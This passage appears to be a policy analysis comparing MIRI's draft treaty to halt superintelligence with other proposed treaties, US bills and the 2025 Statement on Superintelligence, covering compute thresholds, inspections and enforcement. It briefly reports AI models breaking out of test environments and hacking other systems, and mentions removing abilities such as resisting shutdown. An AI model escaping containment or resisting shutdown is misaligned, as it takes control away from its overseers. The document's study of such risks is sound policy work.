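The draft treaty uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips. But MIRI admits that compute tracks capability only roughly. Better data or algorithms can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one, and researchers understand much less about how compute affects capability in post-training and inference than in pre-training.

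Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. AI companies use "scaling laws" to forecast a large model's performance from smaller experiments, but these laws predict a technical measure of error, such as how well the model guesses the next word. Someone would have to work out what a given level of error means for real abilities, such as doing AI research unaided. The forecasts also depend on algorithms and data staying the same, which would be a reasonable assumption several years into a successful halt but is not now.

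MIRI acknowledges that its compute thresholds are a gamble on two assumptions. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. The second is that 10²² FLOP would still be too little even if somebody later did forbidden research, which matters because nobody checks the methods used in runs below that level. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about a million dollars, so if the first assumption is wrong, many people could afford to train a superintelligence.

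The drafters set the training limit below today's frontier because they cannot be sure that somewhat better models would be safe. If they could be sure, they would accept such models, so they did not try to find the level at which AI stops improving. They also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does now. Someone who mainly feared job losses might want a lower limit still, since even slightly better models could put people out of work.

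The largest models already far exceed the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. The total above 10²⁴ must be higher now, but it is hard to say by how much because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, also cautions that its projections miss more models the further a threshold falls behind the frontier. It dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, to February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

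When MIRI published the draft online, one reader argued that the 16-chip limit was far too strict. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had caused no catastrophe, and 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to match one. The reader estimated that even with a 64-chip limit and a tenfold improvement in algorithms, an unmonitored cluster would still need about 50 years to reach the frontier. The drafters replied that most of the disagreement was over whether the danger begins at 10²⁴ or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They added that 8-bit training would halve the reader's time estimates.

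Models of this size have proved survivable, but the argument holds only if algorithms improve no more than tenfold over several decades. That would be very slow by recent standards, and is plausible only if the agreement also holds back research.

Another reader had the opposite worry. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could prevent it. The reader concluded that a plan should not depend on a rule that cannot be enforced. The drafters would probably agree, and they propose to stop people from discovering such an efficient method.

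### Controls on chips and research

Countries would have to give the CTB a register of their covered clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and treat broken chips as working ones until the CTB had certified their destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy chips or the machines that make them, and the Council could cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips before withdrawing.

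At declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If the CTB decided that it could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This is one of the strictest triggers in the draft because it requires no evidence of wrongdoing. A compliant data centre could have to shut down because it used a new kind of chip or software that the inspectors did not understand.

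The checks are mainly meant to distinguish training from inference. The drafters considered this sufficient because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. This may no longer be sufficient.

Article VIII would restrict research because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, which weakens any limit on it, and a single discovery could do this suddenly. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They would restrict work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The CTB would classify this research as either controlled, meaning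 it may continue under supervision, or banned, meaning nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

The CTB would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those. If inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in the training code, they would have evidence that someone had broken the research ban, even if they did not know who invented it.

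American and Chinese officials could catch forbidden research earlier by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because few people do the relevant research. The contributors named in reports on six leading models add up to 2,708, and the drafters estimate a total of about 5,000 at top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The drafters think a large secret programme would probably be discovered, but they are less confident about detecting a handful of people exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary computers.

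One reader summarised Article VIII as setting up a committee to decide what counts as research towards human-level AI, and then banning that research. A member of the team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, since nobody can list future discoveries, but the article depends on words like "significantly" and "dramatically". A breach can be grounds for force, so a country could in principle face an air strike over research that the committee had banned a month earlier.

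### From a suspicion to the use of force

Suppose China suspects an American company of conducting a banned training run at an undeclared site and notifies the United States, the Council and the CTB's Director-General. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled this step, allows ten days.

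If the explanation does not satisfy China, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Both the United States and China must agree to the inspection. The United States then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves it. Both countries must also approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

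If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

Article XII sets the conditions for Protective Actions. There must be "credible evidence" that a country or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other countries promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or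 to retaliate. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the action was justified.

The drafters set short deadlines in the hope that countries would wait for a ruling before attacking. With five days for an explanation and one for access, the process would take about six days even if the Council decided instantly. In that time 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, some 50 times the limit. But a site that large would be very hard to hide, and if its owner had declared it, inspectors would already be there. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would get only about halfway to the limit in the same time. The deadlines therefore seem short enough for the cases in which countries would most need them, as long as the Council also decides quickly, but the draft sets no deadline for its decision.

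### The mutual veto and the earlier version

A more basic problem is that the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own sites. Each can also block a finding that it broke the agreement, because both decisions require consensus. MIRI writes that the Council may act as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, which is hard to reconcile with a Council made up of the two main rivals. Other countries have no veto, and one that suspected the United States would have to persuade the United States to approve the inspection.

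The drafters modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, however, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, so the accused state cannot block it alone.

MIRI had earlier published a version without this veto, as an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which introduces that version, explains that members of Congress, among others, had asked for concrete proposals. It warns that the drafters are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. The text itself, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same limits on training and clusters as the November 2025 agreement, but gives the decisions to different people:

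| | Book version | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Challenge inspection | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Goes ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
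| Emergency change to a limit, after 30 days | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Restricted AI research | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and all approaches to AI beyond machine learning | Work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| List of approved techniques | None | Required above 10²² FLOP |

In the book version, a majority of the Council could have ordered inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre against that country's wishes. That would make the rules easier to enforce, but neither government seems likely to agree to it. The later draft reflects more realistically who holds power, but it is harder to use against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

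The veto makes the agreement stricter in one respect, because either country can block the other's medium-sized projects indefinitely. Inspectors from both countries must approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A government could abuse this to hold back a rival's medical AI, for example, and the draft offers little remedy beyond a complaint to the same Council.

The two countries would also each verify compliance with their own spies and satellites, and the CTB would have to pass everything it learned to both. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, although a government might have innocent reasons for keeping foreigners out of a military site.

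Later publications changed little. The version that Scher and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) keeps all the numbers, adds a reference to the 2025 public statement against superintelligence, and omits the full treaty text, which is in the original paper. MIRI's May 2026 summary also keeps the numbers.

### A country acting alone

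If the United States vetoed an inspection, China could still take Protective Actions under Article XII, which do not require the Council's permission. A country needs credible evidence to take them, but it judges for itself whether its evidence is credible. China might therefore attack a site that an inspection would have shown to be harmless.

The presumption about unauthorised training makes this more likely, because China would only need evidence of a single unauthorised run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would not have to show that the company was close to superintelligence, or even interested in it. A strike would still have to be proportionate, however, and bombing a data centre over a million-dollar training run seems disproportionate.

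The Council's review afterwards would be a weak safeguard, since China could veto any finding against itself. The United States would also be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate after a strike on its own soil.

Scher and colleagues answer that countries will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that being explicit about force strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder. They have a point, since the draft gives countries a much clearer line than MAIM does, several chances to settle a dispute before anyone attacks, and a duty to explain an attack publicly. But one government still decides on its own, at the last step, whether its rival has crossed that line.

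Some critics object more to the treatment of countries that never signed. Those countries would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions or attack for breaking rules they had not accepted. The drafters argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and MIRI has since likened the agreement to a defensive military coalition. The drafters expect most countries to join, because members could go on buying chips and running existing AI models while outsiders could not. That seems a strong incentive for a country with no chip industry, though it would matter less to one that could make its own chips.

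### Emergency changes and withdrawal

The Director-General can change the limits on training, clusters and research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

Suppose researchers find a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, and the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. If one of the two countries wants to exploit the discovery, it can withhold its approval, and the old limit, now ten times too high, returns a month later. The country might be able to block the change sooner, because Council members can veto the CTB's decisions and the draft treaty does not specify whether this includes emergency ones.

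Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. It would, but it would also make it hard to tighten a limit that better algorithms have made less effective. It might be better for emergency changes to stay in force unless both countries voted to reverse them.

Withdrawal requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing country must hand over or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. A country leaving in good faith might accept these terms, but one that meant to build superintelligence would have no reason to give notice or surrender its chips. The drafters point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

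The drafters considered stronger measures. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or design chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A more drastic option was to destroy all AI chips and the factories that make them. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. As a result, a country that openly broke the agreement could immediately start a very large training run on chips it already had.

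When a reader called the withdrawal terms underdeveloped, one of the drafters admitted having little expertise in the area and expected negotiators to rework them. The reader also asked why any superpower would give up so much power. The draft assumes that at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence, and its authors accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough.

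### Whether to halt AI or slow it down

Some critics share MIRI's fear of superintelligence but would rather slow AI development than halt it. They doubt a halt could last for decades, because governments change, and one critic reported that such agreements often broke down in war games. If time is likely to be limited, they argue, people should use it to develop the most capable models they can confidently control, and use those models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A ban on most AI research would also slow that work.

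Defenders of the draft reply that safety researchers who needed a large amount of computing power could ask the governing body for it, and that the CTB can already authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as safety tests. But either the United States or China could veto the exemption. A safety project that needed a powerful model would depend on good relations between the two, and each might suspect the other of using safety as an excuse.

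Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI could solve alignment in time. The first models capable of helping might be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and making them more capable would also make them more dangerous. The critics accept that this could happen, and would halt at that point. The two sides disagree largely about whether some models are capable enough to do useful alignment research and still weak enough to control. If such models are possible, the draft would forbid building them without special permission. If they are not, slowing down would mean approaching the danger more gradually, with no reliable way to tell when to stop.

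## Other draft treaties, policy plans and bills

Campaigners and legislators have published several other proposals since 2023, none of which is law. The proposals differ in what they would measure and how strict they would be. Some would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, as MIRI's would. Others would ban particular abilities, take effect only after a model fails a safety test, or limit how fast AI improves.

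### A treaty that would outlaw existing models

The draft treaty that Andrea Miotti co-wrote in 2023 sets the same ceiling that MIRI later chose, 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI would stop new training above that ceiling but let people keep using existing models, while Miotti's draft also bans owning, running or sharing a model above it. That ban would have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with more than ten times the limit and released earlier that year.

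Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits, risk assessments and forecasts of a model's dangerous abilities. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²¹ FLOP in about 17 hours, so these rules would apply to many university labs. The treaty text gives no calculation for either number and calls both imperfect proxies. Countries would meet in Geneva every year to review the ceiling.

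Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers mostly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so on a literal reading very little of their computation would count. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting 8-bit operations in full. Miotti's draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little computation they use, but it has no test for recognising either.

Each country would police its own companies and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. The draft does not authorise force, and countries would have to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A country could leave with six months' notice, half the period MIRI proposes, and would not have to give up its chips. The treaty would take effect once any two countries ratified it, so it could be in force without binding any country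 that trains large models.

Countries would have to test regularly whether they could stop a training run before it crossed the ceiling or immediately afterwards, and whether they could cut off access to a dangerous model. Most other plans lack such a requirement. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), a US bill would put a similar duty on companies, requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This duty would not specify when to act, but a trigger is of little use if nobody can carry out the response.

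### Bans on particular abilities

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban superintelligence itself and three things its authors see as routes to it: AI that improves other AI at machine speed, AI that can break out of the environment its developers keep it in, and AI whose limits the developer cannot establish in advance. The plan also includes a licensing system with limits on training compute that regulators could lower as algorithms improved.

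The ban on AI improving AI resembles the trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues defend under MAIM, but it would take effect earlier because it doesn't require the research to be fully automated. Developers would therefore find it harder to evade the ban by keeping people in a few jobs. However, the ban would be harder to apply, because AI already assists human researchers at the leading companies, and a regulator would have to decide how much of that help counts as one system improving another.

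A different problem with banning the ability to escape is that existing models may already have it. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A government could have adopted the ban as a precaution in 2024, but now it would probably have to withdraw products that people use. ControlAI might say that these escapes prove the ban is needed.

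In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes triggers based on both abilities and computation. He breaks AGI down into autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from having all three at once. A program that predicts protein shapes can be highly intelligent in one narrow field, and a self-driving car is autonomous, but neither could replace people across the economy or take control from them. Aguirre would regulate such systems lightly. For systems strong in all three, he wants advance approval and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove negligence.

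Above that, he would set hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one, until countries agreed to lift them. The training cap is about twice the size of the largest training runs of 2025, so it would have left the models of that time legal but stopped developers from using much more compute.

Aguirre's cap on running speed addresses AI research done by existing models, which MIRI's draft largely does not address. But the cap is high, equal to the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a speed-up from automated research, and their example has 10,000 copies of an AI working together. Even if a regulator treated those copies as a single system, each could still use ten H100s, which might be enough for that speed-up.

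### Waiting for a test result

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2024, government AI safety institutes would test the most capable models. No restrictions would apply until the institutes judged that AI was getting too close to escaping human control, at which point every signatory would halt unsafe training within its borders. A later paper by Barten and two co-authors adds a compute threshold, above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management.

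This makes the treaty much easier to sign. A government that thinks the danger is hype would expect the condition never to be met, so it would see little to lose by signing, while a government that takes the danger seriously would get a commitment to stop. Under MIRI's draft, the sceptical government would have to give up frontier AI immediately because of an argument it does not believe.

A model can be tested only after it is built, so if the test finds that it is already dangerous, a halt to further training comes too late for that model. The developer may be running it internally, and a spy may have copied it. The treaty therefore has to act on a weaker warning sign, and experts would disagree about which sign is close enough. The treaty also depends on reliable tests and on each institute's willingness to report a result that would shut down its own country's leading companies.

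Similarly, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems, and on whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Someone who agrees will prefer a conditional trigger, because a fixed cap treats careful and careless developers alike. MIRI would reply that nobody yet knows how to be careful enough.

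### Bans and pauses in Congress

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill he drafted with Casar would make the ban permanent. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department wrote safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. A company that broke the rules could face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

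Under Sanders and Casar's definition, the AI that would have to be destroyed includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is roughly what most people mean by AGI, and considerably weaker than what they usually mean by superintelligence. Axios noted that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman is right, the bill would ban a product already in use.

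*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, describes the definition differently, as AI that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. A court would probably treat the two versions very differently, since a model can match people at many tasks and still be worse at others. The bill's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, would exempt Astra more clearly but be nearly as hard to apply as MIRI's definition.

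Sanders had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Construction is a trigger that anyone can see, but the bill would not cover existing data centres, so companies could keep training models in them and improving their algorithms.

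### Bills that would test models first

The other American bills are closer to Barten's treaty, in that someone examines a model and the government decides how to respond to the result.

The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It applies to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would test these systems for dangerous behaviour, and companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A large AI company might decide it could afford the minimum fine, which comes to $365 million a year.

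The main purpose of the tests in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to inform Congress. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. MIRI welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, partly because the department would have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and could consider nationalising them to prevent it.

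The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) counts both a model's original training run and any later substantial modification towards that total. MIRI's draft leaves this open, although under Trahan's bill a developer could still argue that a change was not substantial. Companies that spend more on AI development face further duties. Trahan has since revised the bill, and it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

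Two stronger proposals appeared in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, and independent organisations would do the checks. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before deployment, even for internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block any release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

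The trigger that most worries MAIM's supporters is automated research, which a company could do internally without releasing the model. If approval applied only at release, as Hashim and colleagues describe it under MONITOR, the company might reach superintelligence before it had to apply for a licence.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would take effect only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A harm threshold reflects what people care about better than a count of computing operations does, but the government would have to forecast what a model might do, and a company could dispute the forecast. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous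 release than it is now.

All of these remain proposals. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sanders and Casar's bill was unlikely to pass under a Republican majority, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which should improve the bills' chances, but a president can still veto them. SAFE is the only one of the three December proposals with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

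### Why the compute limits differ so much

The numerical thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a millionfold difference. The last column shows how long 100,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold under MIRI's assumptions.

| Proposal | Date | Line | What happens above it | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap treaty | 2023 | 10²¹ FLOP | Safety rules apply | 10 seconds |
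| MIRI draft treaty | November 2025 | 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval | 2 minutes |
| Global compute cap treaty | 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training, owning and using the model | 3 hours |
| MIRI draft treaty | November 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training | 3 hours |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Federal testing | 12 days |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | July 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer comes under the Act | 12 days |
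| *Keep the Future Human* | March 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban on training | 4 months |
| *Keep the Future Human* | March 2025 | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Ban on running the model | Not applicable |

The thresholds differ much less when grouped by what they trigger. The low thresholds in the two treaties only place a developer under supervision. The American threshold of 10²⁶ has the same effect, but it is much higher because Congress wants to cover a few dozen of the largest models and leave out universities and start-ups. Legislators can set this kind of threshold without much precision, since a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork or one unexamined model.

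The ban in Aguirre's plan starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the 10²⁴ FLOP in the treaties. MIRI sets its ban below the frontier, whereas Aguirre sets his just above the frontier of early 2025 and relies on licences and liability to deal with dangerous models below that threshold. His plan would fail if regulators approved a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without noticing that it was uncontrollable. MIRI's ban would probably prevent such a model from being trained, but it would also prevent many useful ones.

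A proposal's date also affects how strict its compute ceiling is. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, training with 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 achieved what took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2023, so MIRI's ceiling is looser in practice than Miotti's, although the number is the same. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher. If a treaty froze training at 10²⁴ FLOP but didn't restrict research, it would take a little over six years (3^6.3 ≈ 1,000) for the treaty to allow models as capable as Aguirre's cap allows at the start.

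### Limits on how fast AI improves

Unlike any of the older plans, the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or in what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would put the main trigger under MAIM into domestic law, and evaluators inside the company, rather than foreign spies, would check compliance.

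A cap on the rate of AI progress delays a dangerous system but doesn't stop developers from eventually building it. Suppose that such a system needs 1,000 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) as today's best model. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers get there in three years. If a regulator holds the growth to threefold a year, they take about 6.3 years. A cap on the level of AI, set anywhere below the danger point, would stop them until somebody lifted it.

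Regulators can limit how fast models improve without knowing where the danger begins. A fixed ceiling such as MIRI's has to be set below that point, whereas a rate limit can keep each new model only modestly better than the last, so that evaluators have a chance to notice trouble while it is small. This suits the critics of MIRI's draft who would rather slow AI down than halt it, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks tests cannot reveal the danger in time.

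CAISI might prefer to limit computation rather than capabilities, because computation is easier to measure. But if it let training runs grow only threefold a year while algorithms also improved threefold, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. In the example above, developers would reach the danger point in about 3.1 years, hardly later than with no limit. A limit on capabilities would avoid this loophole, provided companies and officials could agree on how to measure them.

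A country that slows down alone also gives up its lead. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, China would close the six-month gap that Wildeford and Delaney estimated in a year. It might take longer, since Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, but the lead would still shrink. In a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

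The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides' office presents as a response to that statement, would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their successors on their own. The bill sets no limit, but a limit on the rate would require this sort of measurement, and it would be sensible to start measuring well before anyone has to enforce one.

Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the Act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. By then, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers would need only about a fifth as much computation to reach a given capability.

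### Whether any government has declared a trigger

No government appears to have said publicly that it would act against another state's AI project if that project reached a particular point. All the bills described here apply to companies under American law. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but those restrictions apply whatever Chinese developers achieve, so they have no trigger in the MAIM papers' sense.

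Of these documents, the Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to a deterrent threat. It would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. A foreign government could read this as a warning, but the bill does not specify which developments abroad would lead to which responses, and it contains no threat of sabotage or force.

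In September 2026, all G20 members, including the United States and China, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Governments that do not want a special regulator for their own AI companies seem unlikely to announce soon that they would attack AI companies in another country.

Some governments may have set red lines privately. Intelligence agencies and military planners prepare for events their governments never discuss publicly, and a leader might warn a rival in confidence to avoid a public crisis. But a threat can deter only a government that knows about it. If no such warnings exist, or if they have not reached the people who decide how quickly to build, the leading AI projects are going ahead without the mutual understanding that Hendrycks and Khoja hope states will develop.

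## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the conditions for lifting a ban

No government has announced a trigger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and more than 70,000 people have signed it. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. It also requires "strong public buy-in".

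Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories who rarely agree. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. So did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Don Beyer, one of the representatives behind the SAFE AI Act.

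Almost 65,000 people, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed the statement within weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The latest count is 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### A ban with no starting line

In March 2023 the same institute had asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That letter gave a rough threshold and duration for the restriction. The 2025 statement does not specify an amount of computation, a test or a dangerous ability, so nobody could use it to tell which training run would first break the ban.

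Even "development" is open to interpretation. Several companies say superintelligence is their goal, so on a broad reading they are already developing it, while on a narrow reading only the final training run would count. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, takes a middle position and would forbid any action with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. Someone would still have to estimate that chance and decide what counts as substantial.

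Signatories also differ over whether they asked for a ban. The institute's newsletter used the word "ban" in its headline, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell saw the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's looser version only requires the AI to outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The difference matters for an AI like the one Ball imagined in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate about the statement. That AI has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up AI research, and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. Ball expected something like it by about 2030 and thought it need not be dangerous.

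That system would be legal under the preamble as long as people were still better at a fair number of other things, but it might well be illegal under the press release. Sanders and Casar's bill would probably require its destruction, since the bill covers AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks. MIRI's definition would exempt the system unless it could also plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its developer would almost certainly have broken MIRI's training limit already.

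### Whether a ban needs a definition

Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects that a ban would require a law that defines what it bans, and he thinks any definition would also cover systems that people want. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, went further and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

The statement's defenders answered that it sets a goal and leaves the policy to be worked out. Mowshowitz reports several of these replies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, signed because he thought the statement was common sense, and said that much work remained to turn it into policy. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people first need to learn how many others share their view, and can then make specific plans. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said people were right to call for a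 ban on child labour before defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

The comparison with child labour defends the campaign well but is less useful for drafting the law. Legislators who set the minimum working age too low can raise it a few years later. Drafters who fear that a mistake about superintelligence would be irreversible will choose an early line such as MIRI's, even though it would also block the useful systems that Ball wants to protect. Someone who signed to stop a machine far beyond human ability could therefore get a much stricter treaty than they intended.

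Tegmark gave a different answer in Shapira's debate, saying that the law need not define superintelligence. A company would instead have to persuade independent experts that its system was safe enough, as drug companies do with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The experts would reject the system if the company could not show, for instance, that it would not overthrow the government. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system. He expected people whose jobs or businesses were threatened by AI to use the regulator to block it.

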